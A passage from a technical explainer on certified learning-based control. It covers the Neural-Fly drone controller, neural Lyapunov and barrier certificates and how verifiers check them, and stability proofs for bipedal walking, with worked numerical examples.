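The constants C₁ to C₃ depend on the gains and the features. The term d is the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, ε is measurement noise, and a′ is the speed at which the wind's coefficients change. The term λ‖a‖ is the error added by the leak. For example, with a single constant feature, K = 5, Λ = 2, P = R = 1, λ = 0.1 and a steady wind force of 2 newtons, the estimate settles at 1.85 newtons. The missing 0.15 newtons push the drone 1.5 cm off its path. Because of the leak, the proof does not require persistent excitation, so the drone needn't make extra movements to identify all its coefficients.

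O'Connell and colleagues' convergence proof also holds when the features are always zero, because the feedback −Ks stabilises the drone without them. The theorem therefore guarantees that a bad network at worst enlarges the ball. Experiments are needed to show whether a trained network makes it smaller.

### Wind-tunnel results

The drone flew a figure of eight, 2.5 metres wide, in front of a wall of 1,296 fans. O'Connell and colleagues compared Neural-Fly with a nonlinear controller that slowly accumulates corrections, with L1 adaptive control, and with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which calculates the missing force from the measured acceleration. They also tested Neural-Fly with a constant in place of the learned features, and with features learned on a different, smaller drone. The mean position errors in centimetres were:

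| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 8.5 ± 2.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, constant feature | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, other drone's features | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

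The constant feature performed much like INDI, so most of the gain came from the learned features. Even in a steady wind, the force changes as the drone turns, so a method that estimates the force directly always lags behind. The learned features account for this change immediately, so the coefficients have to change only when the wind changes.

The fastest wind was twice as fast as any in the training data. At that speed, Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrank from 54 per cent in still air to 14 per cent. O'Connell (2023), in *Methods for Robust Learning-Based Control*, likewise notes some mismatch between predicted and measured forces, especially in faster winds. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to 4.9 m/s, Neural-Fly's mean error was 7.5 cm.

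### Obstacles, motor limits and unfamiliar wind

The theorem does not account for obstacles. In another test, the 85 cm wide drone flew safely through 110 cm wide gates in a 3.1 m/s wind, with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm. A proof of safe passage would require a numerical value for the ball's radius that is smaller than that clearance, but the radius depends on d, which nobody knows for every state and wind. The drone would also have to be inside the ball before it reached the gate. In the fastest wind, the mean error alone would have been most of the clearance.

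*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which sets error bounds from a model's recent errors, to a network that keeps adapting in flight. A predictive controller then plans a path with a margin around it equal to the error bound. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated quadrotor in wind. A conformal guarantee typically covers only how often the bound holds.

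The theorem also assumes that the controller can apply any force it calculates. The real drone's rotors could lift 2.2 times its weight, so it could accelerate upwards at no more than about 12 m/s². When the controller calls for more than that, the update keeps adapting to an error that no coefficients can correct. The redesigned X-15 controller was built to avoid this problem. O'Connell and colleagues leave behaviour near the motor limits to future work.

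A failed motor is an extreme case, since its limit is zero. In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023) adapted the Neural-Fly update to find failed motors and redistribute thrust among the others to try to prevent saturation. They report that this took less than a second in flight tests. In tests described in O'Connell's thesis, on an aircraft with more rotors than it needs, the method identified some failures instantly but others only after 5 to 10 seconds. According to Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail*, the method locates the fault from the control signals, so the motors do not need extra sensors.

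The term d includes any wind force that the four features cannot represent. O'Connell and colleagues prove that a product φ(x)a(w) can approximate any analytic force as closely as desired, given enough features, but they do not prove that four are enough. A sudden gust also causes problems because it makes a′ very large. If the controller adapts to a brief push, it may still compensate for it after the push has ended. *Dual Gradient Consensus for Adaptive Learning to Transient Out-of-Distribution Disturbances* (2026) describes a method that tries to avoid this by adapting only to lasting or periodic effects, such as a wind field or a payload.

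*Neural-ESO* (2026) instead adds a disturbance observer, a filter that uses the drone's motion to estimate the force the network does not predict. Its stability proof requires errors to shrink each time they pass around the loop between the network and the observer, which is called a small-gain condition. The designer first chooses the network's Lipschitz limit to balance accuracy and robustness, then tunes the observer for the remaining error. Of these recent designs, this is the most direct successor to Neural Lander, with a stability condition and experiments on a real quadrotor in ground effect.

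When drones fly in tight formation, much of the force missing from each drone's physics model comes from its neighbours' airflow. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) restricts the form of the learned force so that the controller can calculate how the force is about to change and tilt the drone in advance. In hardware tests, this method tracked as well as a predictive controller with an unrestricted network, using a twentieth of the computation.

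### Racing without a stability proof

In drone racing, the network itself controls the drone. Autonomous drones first beat human champions in 2023, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025). *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that defeated three human world champions in a knockout tournament and reached 100 km/h, using one camera and motion sensors on board. Its control network, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In Neural-Fly's gate test, the drone followed its path at up to 2.7 m/s, about a tenth of the speed the *MonoRace* drone reached.

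MonoRace has no conventional controller to which a proof like Neural-Fly's could apply. Such a proof would also suit racing poorly, because Neural-Fly's theorem ignores motor limits, and a drone must fly near those limits to complete a fast lap. The three match victories are evidence of skill but little evidence of reliability. If each match counts as an independent trial, three successes are compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

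Work has since moved to races between several drones. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) put autonomous drones on a track with an expert human pilot and delayed the drones' start by 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times. *On Your Own* (2025) reports professional-level racing without external cameras, and lists safety and reliable state estimation at extreme speeds among the open research questions.

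## Proving the trained network itself stable

A racing drone's network sends commands straight to the motors, so a stability proof has to cover the network. Nobody can derive a Lyapunov function by hand for a controller with thousands of trained weights, so researchers train the function too, often as a second network. They then run a program called a verifier to check it at every state in a region. A trained function that passes the check is called a neural certificate.

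### A certificate that holds only in a region

A system with one state is enough to show what such a certificate covers. Let x⁺ be the next state and

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with u = −x clipped to [−1, 1]

Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent at every step. The command −x would shrink it to a fifth of its size, but the motor can't deliver more than 1 in either direction. This controller is already a small neural network. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which turn an input z into max(0, z), and two of them suffice here:

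u = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1

The Lyapunov function is V = x². For |x| ≤ 1 the next state is 0.2x, so V falls by 96 per cent. From x = 3 the state moves to 2.6, and V falls from 9 to 6.76. At x = 5 the next state is 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so V stays at 25. From x = 6 the state moves to 6.2 and keeps growing. V decreases only for 0 < |x| < 5, so the certificate holds only in that region. Better training would not enlarge the region, because at x = 5 even the full command only holds the state in place.

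Most certificates also require a minimum rate of decrease:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10 per cent per step, but the certified region shrinks to about |x| ≤ 3.97.

### Training against counterexamples

The usual training method is counterexample-guided synthesis, which *PolarNet* (2026) describes as the common scheme behind neural Lyapunov control. It repeats three steps:

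1. The learner adjusts the controller and V until the decrease condition holds at a finite set of states.
2. A search looks for a state that violates the condition, called a counterexample.
3. The learner adds the counterexample to its training data and returns to step 1. The loop ends when a verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

Suppose the controller in the example starts with u = −0.1x. From x = 2 the state moves to 2.2, and V rises from 4 to 4.84. This counterexample makes the learner increase the gain. At a gain of 0.3, no counterexample remains among the states with |x| < 5.

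V also has to be zero at the target x* and positive everywhere else. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, explain why a plain ReLU network φ usually fails at this. It is linear in pieces, and the target most likely lies inside a piece, so the function slopes below zero on one side of it. They therefore use

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + ‖R(x − x*)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and R is a trained matrix. If R is large enough, the last term keeps V positive near the target. Taking the absolute value of φ(x) − φ(x*) as well makes V positive everywhere, which leaves only the decrease condition to check.

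The choice of region can make the loop run for ever. If the condition has to hold in the whole box from −6 to 6, the search keeps returning states such as 6, which no controller can repair. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, met this problem with a quadrotor, for which they could always find another counterexample. Their remedy was to require, for every state in the box B, that

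(V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ ∈ B) or V(x) ≥ ρ

The decrease condition now has to hold only where V is below ρ. In the example, ρ = 15.8 works with κ = 0.1. During training, a penalty pushes V below ρ at states the designer wants in the region, since otherwise the learner could satisfy the condition with a tiny region. After training, the computer looks for the largest valid ρ by bisection.

Earlier methods ran a full verifier in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues instead used projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. This is fast but can miss a counterexample, so they ran the verifier after training. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends its first training stage when the violation rate drops below 1 per cent. This rule is sensible but does not prove the network stable, because the remaining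 violations may lie on the robot's path.

### How a verifier covers every state

**Satisfiability solvers** look for a state in the region that violates the condition. If the solver shows that none exists, the certificate is valid. The solver dReal can work with the robot's own equations because it accepts sines and other nonlinear functions. It checks the condition only to within a numerical tolerance, so a counterexample it reports may not be a real violation. Near the target, the decrease in V becomes smaller than this tolerance. In the example, V falls by 0.96x², so with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the solver cannot confirm the decrease within about 0.001 of the target. Some certificates leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove only that the robot reaches it, but the method in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) covers the neighbourhood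 too. The solvers become slow when the controller, dynamics and V are all complicated, and they make little use of graphics processors.

**Mixed-integer programming** gives every ReLU neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. Once these variables are fixed, everything else is linear. The solver searches through the combinations and can discard many at once. The result is exact, and if the certificate fails, the solver finds the worst violation. With V = |x| and the box from −6 to 6, it would return x = 6 or x = −6, where V rises by 0.2. However, 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so the designer has to approximate even the sine in a pendulum's equation.

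**Bound propagation** calculates a lower bound on the decrease V(x) − V(x⁺) over a box of states. If the bound is positive, V is proved to decrease from every state in the box. The crudest version uses intervals. For 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 in the example, V(x) is at least 4 and V(x⁺) is at most 2.6² = 6.76, so the decrease is at least −2.76. This proves nothing, although the true decrease is never below 2.04. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest x with the largest x⁺, which cannot occur together. If the interval is cut into four equal parts, all four bounds are positive, and the lowest is 0.80.

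Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how x⁺ depends on x. On the same interval,

x² ≥ 5x − 6.25 and (x⁺)² ≤ 4x⁺ − 3.64 = 4.8x − 7.64

The decrease is therefore at least 0.2x + 1.39, which is never below 1.79, and the proof needs no cuts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how their verifier carries such bounds through the controller, the dynamics and V. Each ReLU neuron that could be either active or inactive loosens the bounds. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the upper bound is the line (z + 1)/2, which is 0.5 at z = 0 although the neuron's output there is 0. The verifier cuts any box whose bound is inconclusive, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before the verifier reaches a conclusion, it returns "unknown".

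The tool in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines exact geometry with branching. It lists all the regions in which the network V is linear. Within each region, V is positive everywhere if it is positive at the corners. Its slope is also constant, so the robot's equations are the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. The tool then applies branching to those equations without approximating them by linear pieces. In one example with two states and eight neurons, it split the box into 16 regions and found violations in ten, which it returned to the learner.

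Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The task gets harder as the dimension grows because the network can divide the state space into more regions. A single layer of 32 ReLU neurons can produce at most 529 regions in two dimensions, about 1.1 million in six, and about 460 million in twelve.

### Neural barrier certificates

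The same loop and verifiers work for a barrier function h, which can also be a network. In continuous time, the condition is h′ ≥ −αh at every state with h ≥ 0, where h′ is the rate of change of h under the controller and α is a positive number. A certificate of this kind proves that a robot that starts where h ≥ 0 stays there, but not that it reaches a target. The designer also has to check that no state with h ≥ 0 is a failure, because if h were positive inside a wall, the certificate would allow the robot to hit it.

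If a safety filter will choose the command, the condition only requires that some available command satisfy it at each state. Li and colleagues point out that for many robots h′ depends linearly on the command, so the verifier needs to try only the extreme commands. For the cart that approaches a wall, with h = s − v²/10, full braking at 5 m/s² gives

h′ = −v + (v/5) × 5 = 0

This satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0, so h is a valid barrier function for every speed and distance.

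### From a pendulum to a quadrotor with lidar

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, certified a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons that balanced a simulated pendulum. The pendulum has two states, its angle and its rate of rotation. The prior model assumed too low a mass and no friction, and a Gaussian process learned the error. The computer checked the condition on a grid with spacing τ:

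U(x) < V(x) − Lτ

Here U(x) is an upper confidence bound on V at the next state, and L limits how much the change in V can vary between grid points. With L = 4 and τ = 0.01, the proof covers the area around a grid point only if V falls by more than 0.04 at that point. V cannot fall that far close to the target, where it is already smaller than 0.04, so the proof leaves a gap there, which a finer grid makes smaller.

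The algorithm started from a controller that was safe in a small region and took measurements only where the pendulum could recover. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum had never fallen. To learn faster, Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the theoretical confidence factor with 2, which weakened the guarantee so that it applied to each state separately rather than to all states at once. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, as in reachability analysis.

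Chang, Roohi and Gao replaced the grid with a satisfiability solver in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). V was a neural network, but according to Dai and colleagues the controllers were linear. Yang and colleagues report that the method had difficulties with systems of more than two states. They also note that it allowed the pendulum's motor to exert up to 8.15 times the maximum torque from gravity, which makes balancing easy.

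Dai and colleagues trained networks for both the controller and V, and believed they were the first to certify such a pair. They used mixed-integer programming on a pendulum, a quadrotor in a vertical plane and a quadrotor in three dimensions, which usually have two, six and twelve states. The certified region was a level set of V that fits inside the verified box. To make the exact check possible, they replaced each robot's equations with a network trained to imitate them, so the twelve-state proof applies to that approximation of the quadrotor.

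Yang and colleagues used bound propagation on the nonlinear equations and reported these verification times:

| System | Coordinates in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state measured | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle that follows a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor, full state measured | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours |

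For the fully measured pendulum and the vehicle, the certified regions contained those of all the earlier methods in the comparison. For the quadrotors, Yang and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the region, which give little indication of its size in six or eight dimensions.

Yang and colleagues certified neural controllers for a pendulum with only an angle sensor and a quadrotor with lidar. As far as they knew, these were the first certified neural controllers that did not measure the full state. Another network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements. The proof has to cover the estimation error in each state variable as well as the state itself, which doubles the number of coordinates. The pendulum's motor could produce only a third of the largest gravity torque, so it could not hold the pendulum still at more than about 19 degrees from upright. The quadrotor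 had to fly at constant height using six lidar rays with a range of 5 metres.

Bound propagation scaled better than the mixed-integer verifier of Wu and colleagues (2023) on three test systems. The mixed-integer verifier was faster on a pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds against 11.3, but slower on a four-state cart-pole, taking 448 seconds against 129. On a six-state model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, it took 1,935 seconds against 217. However, Yang and colleagues found that its code had skipped parts of the box, and the corrected version failed on the aircraft model.

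Later work has mainly made certificates easier to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applied certified training to this problem, so that the learner maximises the verifier's lower bound instead of correcting individual states. Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their tool lists the regions of a network over 150 times faster than competing tools and proves the stability of systems on which leading verifiers fail. For a three-state system that holds an iron ball at a fixed height, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) derives a controller from measurements and certifies it with dReal.

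*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the planar quadrotor as a test case, with a small ReLU network replacing the quadrotor's equations. Yang and colleagues said they had not yet tried camera images or point clouds as sensor inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues assume continuously differentiable dynamics, which excludes the impact of a foot on the ground. These methods are still far from handling humanoid robots, which combine such impacts with many more states and much larger policies.

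### A proof about a model and an ideal sensor

The main objection to all these certificates is that the verifier checks equations that the robot may not follow exactly. Suppose the state in the example really grows by 25 per cent per step instead of 20. The boundary then moves from 5 to 4. A state of 4.5 is inside the certified region, but the next state is 4.625, and the state keeps growing. An error of about 4 per cent in one number has made the certificate wrong for a fifth of the region it covers. When a network replaces the dynamics, its errors add to those in the physical model.

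The same objection applies to sensors. Yang and colleagues allow the observer to start with a wrong estimate, but they assume the lidar returns the exact distance along every ray. Real lidar measurements are noisy, and some surfaces return no usable signal.

One reply is to certify the controller for a whole range of disturbances w. Li and colleagues give the condition

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

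where f now includes the controller, and ψ(w) limits how much a disturbance can add to V. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a robot with V ≤ ρ stays there, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. In the example, a disturbance of up to 0.2 reduces the certified region to |x| < 4, and the state ends up within 0.25 of zero instead of converging exactly. This certificate also covers the system that grows by 25 per cent, since the extra 0.05x stays below 0.2 throughout the region. But the verifier has to search all combinations of states and disturbances, so each disturbance adds a coordinate.

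The designer still needs to know the largest possible disturbance, which can be estimated from data. Schoellig and colleagues explain that a proof can treat a learned model's error as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a probability distribution, which they got from their Gaussian process. If measurements in the example reduced the error bound from 0.2 to 0.05, the certified region would grow from 4 to 4.75. But a learned bound can be wrong, as it was when the Berkeley quadrotor's first updated safe set was too large.

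For sensors, the more immediate difficulty is computation time. If each of the quadrotor's six lidar rays had its own error, the proof would have to cover 14 coordinates instead of eight, and the eight-coordinate proof already took most of a working day.

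## Proving that a biped's gait is stable

Walking has hybrid dynamics because the robot's velocities jump whenever a foot lands, so proofs that assume smooth motion do not cover it. Grizzle and Westervelt, in *Hybrid Zero Dynamics of Planar Bipedal Walking*, also name the one-sided contact forces between robot and ground as a reason why models of walking are hybrid. During a step the model is

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

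and at an impact it is

x⁺ = Δ(x⁻)

where x⁻ and x⁺ are the states just before and just after the foot lands. The robot's posture stays the same at that instant, but its velocities change. A Lyapunov function that falls throughout the step may therefore jump up again at the end of it.

The foot also complicates the proof, because it is not bolted to the floor like the base of a robot arm. The ground can push on the foot but not pull it, and friction limits the sideways force. If the controller's commands require forces that the ground cannot supply, the foot lifts or slips and the equations no longer apply. Many research bipeds also have point feet, which cannot exert a torque on the ground. Engineers call such a robot underactuated because it has fewer motors than angles to control. It may have four motors for five angles, including the one at the standing foot, and gravity and momentum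 determine the remaining motion.

A walking robot also has no target state at which it could settle. Its target is a gait, a motion that repeats with every step. Comparing the robot with a timetable would be misleading, because a robot that walks perfectly but a tenth of a second late would never catch up. Engineers therefore compare its state at the same event in each step, for example just after the impact. The return map P, also called the Poincaré map, gives the state after one impact as a function of the state after the previous one:

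xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ)

A gait is a state x* with P(x*) = x*. Close to it,

xₖ₊₁ − x* ≈ A(xₖ − x*)

where A is the matrix of derivatives of P. The gait is stable if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in size, because small deviations then die out from step to step.

### The rimless wheel

The simplest walking machine is a wheel without a rim that rolls down a slope on its spokes. In this example, the wheel has eight massless spokes of length l, with all its mass at the hub. Neighbouring spokes are 2α = 45° apart, and the slope is γ = 0.08 radians, or about 4.6°. The speed of rotation just after a spoke lands is ω.

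While the wheel pivots over this spoke, its hub drops by 2l sin α sin γ, so ω² grows by 4(g/l) sin α sin γ. When the next spoke lands, the impact removes the part of the hub's velocity that points along that spoke. The rest is cos 2α times the original, and the squared speed shrinks by the square of this factor:

ωₖ₊₁² = cos²(2α) · (ωₖ² + 4(g/l) sin α sin γ)

With g/l = 9.8, this becomes

ωₖ₊₁² = 0.5ωₖ² + 0.60

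The steady value of the squared speed is about 1.20, and every step halves the deviation from it. A wheel that starts at 2.00 is at 1.60 after one step, then 1.40 and 1.30. The wheel has no motor or controller, but its gait is stable because a faster wheel loses more energy at each impact, while the slope supplies the same amount every step.

The formula applies only if the wheel completes the step. After an impact, the new spoke leans back uphill, and the hub has to rise before it can descend. This requires

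ω² > 2(g/l)(1 − cos(α − γ)) ≈ 0.95

At 0.90 the wheel stops short of the top, rolls back and eventually comes to rest on two spokes, although the formula gives a next value of 1.05. Above about 7.5, the hub moves so fast that the ground would have to pull on the spoke to keep it down, so the wheel takes off. The gait's region of attraction therefore runs from 0.95 to about 7.5.

The factor 0.5 does not determine these limits. At the steady speed, a push that slows the wheel by 11 per cent is enough to stop it. On a gentler slope the factor is still 0.5, but the steady speed is lower and the hub has to rise further. On slopes below about 0.068 radians, the steady value would lie under the limit, so the wheel has no gait. A proof based on eigenvalues alone shows that the gait is stable under small deviations, but not how small they must be.

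### Reducing a biped to one number

A planar biped with five angles has ten state variables. Its return map has nine coordinates, because at an impact the swing foot is always at ground height. Westervelt, Grizzle and Koditschek (2001), in *Hybrid Zero Dynamics of Planar Biped Walkers*, reduced such a map to a single coordinate for planar robots that have one motor fewer than they have angles. Their method works as follows:

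1. The designer chooses a quantity θ that increases steadily during a step, such as the forward position of the hip.
2. The designer prescribes the angle of every motorised joint as a function of θ. The errors are y = q_a − y_d(θ), where q_a contains the actual angles and y_d the prescribed ones. If a push moves the robot forward, its joints move on sooner instead of waiting for a clock.
3. The motors drive y and its rate of change to zero. The joints then move as though gears connected them to θ, and only θ and its rate of change remain free. Their motion is called the zero dynamics.
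4. The designer shapes y_d so that a robot with no joint errors before an impact also has none after it. The zero dynamics then continue across impacts, which makes them hybrid.

At an impact θ always has the same value, so a single number describes the robot. In *Zero Dynamics of Underactuated Planar Biped Walkers*, the same three researchers proved that a change of coordinates makes the return map linear:

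zₖ₊₁ = λzₖ + W

Here z is proportional to the square of the robot's angular momentum about its standing foot, λ is the fraction of z that remains after the impact, and W is the amount the step adds to z. The rimless wheel has the same equation, with λ = 0.5 and W = 0.60. The biped's gait is stable if λ is below 1 and the steady value of z, W/(1 − λ), is large enough to carry the robot over the hardest part of the step. In 2004, Westervelt, Buche and Grizzle published walking experiments with controllers of this kind on RABBIT, a five-link robot that moves in a vertical plane.

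### Converging before the next impact

The return map for z assumes that the joint errors are already zero, but a real robot has some, and an impact can enlarge them. In *Rapidly Exponentially Stabilizing Control Lyapunov Functions and Hybrid Zero Dynamics*, Ames, Galloway and colleagues therefore require the errors to shrink faster within each step than the impacts enlarge them.

They collect y and y′ in a vector η and use a control Lyapunov function. Such a function does not come with a particular controller. It only has to be possible, in every state, to find a command that makes it fall fast enough:

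V′ ≤ −(c/ε)V

The designer chooses ε between 0 and 1, and a smaller ε demands faster convergence. The resulting bound on the error after a time t is

‖η(t)‖ ≤ (M/ε) e^(−ct/(2ε)) ‖η(0)‖

with a constant M. Suppose M = 1, c = 2, a step takes half a second, and the impact triples the error. With ε = 0.5, the bound after a step and an impact is 2.2 times the initial error, which proves nothing. With ε = 0.1 it is 0.2 times the initial error. The factor 1/ε allows a larger error at the start of the step, but the exponential more than makes up for it.

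Ames and colleagues proved that if the gait is exponentially stable in the hybrid zero dynamics, a sufficiently small ε makes it exponentially stable in the full model as well. Proving only that the zero dynamics converge at some unspecified rate would not be enough, because every impact disturbs them again.

To construct V, the designer first cancels the known dynamics so that y″ = μ, where μ is a new command. For this linear system, solving a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic V. At every moment, the robot's computer then solves

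minimise μᵀμ subject to V′ ≤ −(c/ε)V

The condition is linear in μ, so this is a quadratic program. If the errors are already shrinking fast enough, the controller adds no correction (μ = 0). On MABEL, another planar robot with five links and point feet, the method produced a stable gait with smoother torques than conventional feedback did.

The experiment also exposed a gap in the proof. In *Torque Saturation in Bipedal Robotic Walking* (Galloway, Sreenath and colleagues, 2013), the team reported that the program had at times called for more than four times the torque that they allowed the leg motors. The software simply cut the excess off, and the robot frequently violated the promised rate of convergence. They therefore included the torque limits in the program:

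minimise μᵀμ + pd² subject to V′ ≤ −(c/ε)V + d and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The variable d permits slower convergence when the motors are too weak, and a large penalty p keeps d small. The computer solved the program 1,000 times a second, taking a few hundred microseconds each time. MABEL took 169 steps before the operator ended the test when the program could exceed the limits for a penalty, compared with 70 steps when the limits were fixed.

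In one simulation with tighter limits, the gait became unstable even though the program respected every constraint. The theorem requires the full rate of convergence, so it no longer applies to a robot that often needs d > 0. The 169 steps are evidence that MABEL tolerated some relaxation. Even if the steps were independent trials, the 3/n rule would make only fall rates above 1.8 per cent per step implausible.

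In *Control Lyapunov Functions for Compliant Hybrid Zero Dynamic Walking*, Reher and Ames (2021) later applied the method to a more complex robot, the biped Cassie. They used a model with flexible parts and a library of gaits for different speeds and directions. Cassie can fall sideways, whereas planar robots such as MABEL have supports that prevent this.

### Landing on stepping stones

A stable gait is not sufficient if the robot has to cross a row of stones. For this task, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, use two barrier functions:

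h₁ = R(τ) − (O − F)

h₂ = R(τ) + (O − F)

F is the horizontal position of the swinging foot, O is the centre of the stone, and τ runs from 0 to 1 during the step. Both functions are non-negative when the foot is within a distance R of the centre. R starts large and shrinks to half the width of the stone at landing, so the foot has room to swing but must end up above the stone.

The motors directly change the foot's acceleration, not its speed, so h′ does not depend on the present command. The controller therefore applies the barrier condition to

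h_e = h′ + βh

with β > 0. As long as h_e stays non-negative, h cannot fall faster than at the rate βh. With β = 5 per second and a fixed boundary, a foot 10 cm inside it may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s.

The quadratic program can combine this condition with the Lyapunov condition and limits on the contact forces. Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, allow the Lyapunov condition to relax but not the barrier condition, so the robot follows its gait less accurately rather than missing a stone. They also require the ground to push upwards and the sideways force to stay below 0.8 times the vertical force. In general, a command that meets all these conditions is not guaranteed to exist.

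A robot that lands on every stone may still fall, because the length of its steps affects its balance. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues point out that a robot cannot cross some arrangements of stones, however well it obeys the barrier condition. In the rimless wheel, for example, increasing α from 22.5° to 25° makes each step about 10 per cent longer. The steady squared speed drops to 0.93, but the wheel needs 1.23 to get over the next spoke. It therefore has no gait with steps of this length, and no controller for the swinging foot could keep it walking.

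### A biped that learned from its own steps

All these proofs start from a model, but robots can also learn to walk without first training in simulation. In the mid-2000s Russ Tedrake, Teresa Weirui Zhang and Sebastian Seung built a small biped at MIT that did so. Its mechanics followed those of passive walkers, which, like the rimless wheel, walk down a gentle slope without motors, but it had four motors. It started walking within a minute and its controller settled after about 20 minutes, quickly enough for it to keep adapting as the ground changed.

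The team formulated the learning problem on the return map, so the learner had to consider only how the state changed from one step to the next. At each step the computer changed the controller's parameters w by a small random amount n and compared the cost J of the step with the expected cost Ĵ. It then updated the parameters by

Δw = −η(J − Ĵ)n

where η is a small learning rate. If the step went better than expected, the parameters moved in the direction of the random change, and otherwise in the opposite direction.

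This rule lowers the average cost but does not rule out a fall during learning. The robot was small and its mechanics already favoured walking, so falls did little harm and useful data came early. Neither would be true of a heavy robot that falls at once under a bad controller.

### Learning how the Lyapunov function really changes

A different approach keeps the quadratic program and learns only the error in its conditions. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, write the true rate of change of V as

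V′ = V̂′ + aᵀu + b

where V̂′ is the rate that the model predicts. Neural networks learn a and b, which depend on the state. This takes fewer outputs than learning the whole error in the dynamics.

Suppose the model is x′ = u, while the real system is x′ = 0.5u + 0.8x. Let V = x²/2, and require V′ ≤ −x². Under the model, u = −x meets this requirement, but on the real system it makes V grow at the rate 0.3x². The real V′ differs from the model's by au + b, where the correct terms are a = −0.5x and b = 0.8x². With these terms, the program gives u = −3.6x, which meets the requirement on the real system.

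The data may not determine these terms. If the robot has only used u = −x, the values a = 0 and b = 1.3x² fit every measurement equally well. With those values, the program returns u = −2.3x, and V falls at only about a third of the required rate. Taylor and colleagues therefore add random changes to the commands during learning, for the same reason that an adaptive controller needs persistent excitation.

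Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, with four states and physical parameters that differed from the model's by up to 10 per cent. The quadratic program based on the inaccurate model failed to follow the planned tilt. After 20 practice runs, the corrected controller followed it better than either that program or a conventional feedback controller. The method assumes that V is also a control Lyapunov function for the real robot. As in the drone proofs, if the error in the estimate of V′ is bounded, so is the final tracking error, but they do not prove that learning makes the estimation error small.

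### Doubling the robot's weight

Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated RABBIT whose masses and inertias were all twice those in the model. One network learned corrections for the Lyapunov condition, two barrier conditions and two contact-force conditions. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised wrong predictions and falls.

On flat ground, the uncorrected program and an L1 adaptive version both failed, while the learned version walked for all ten steps of the test. It also handled an extra 32 kg on the torso, equal to the robot's own weight, although it had not trained with such a load.

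In the main test, RABBIT had to place its foot within a randomly located 5 cm range at each step. In the plotted run, the learned controller hit the range on all 20 steps and respected the friction limit. The uncorrected program missed after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. By the 3/n rule, 20 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 per cent per step.

Training was possible only because the robot did not fall immediately under the uncorrected controller. When the real masses were 0.7 times those in the model, the robot fell after one step, and learning still succeeded. When they were 0.5 times as large as in the model, it fell after 0.06 seconds, and learning failed.

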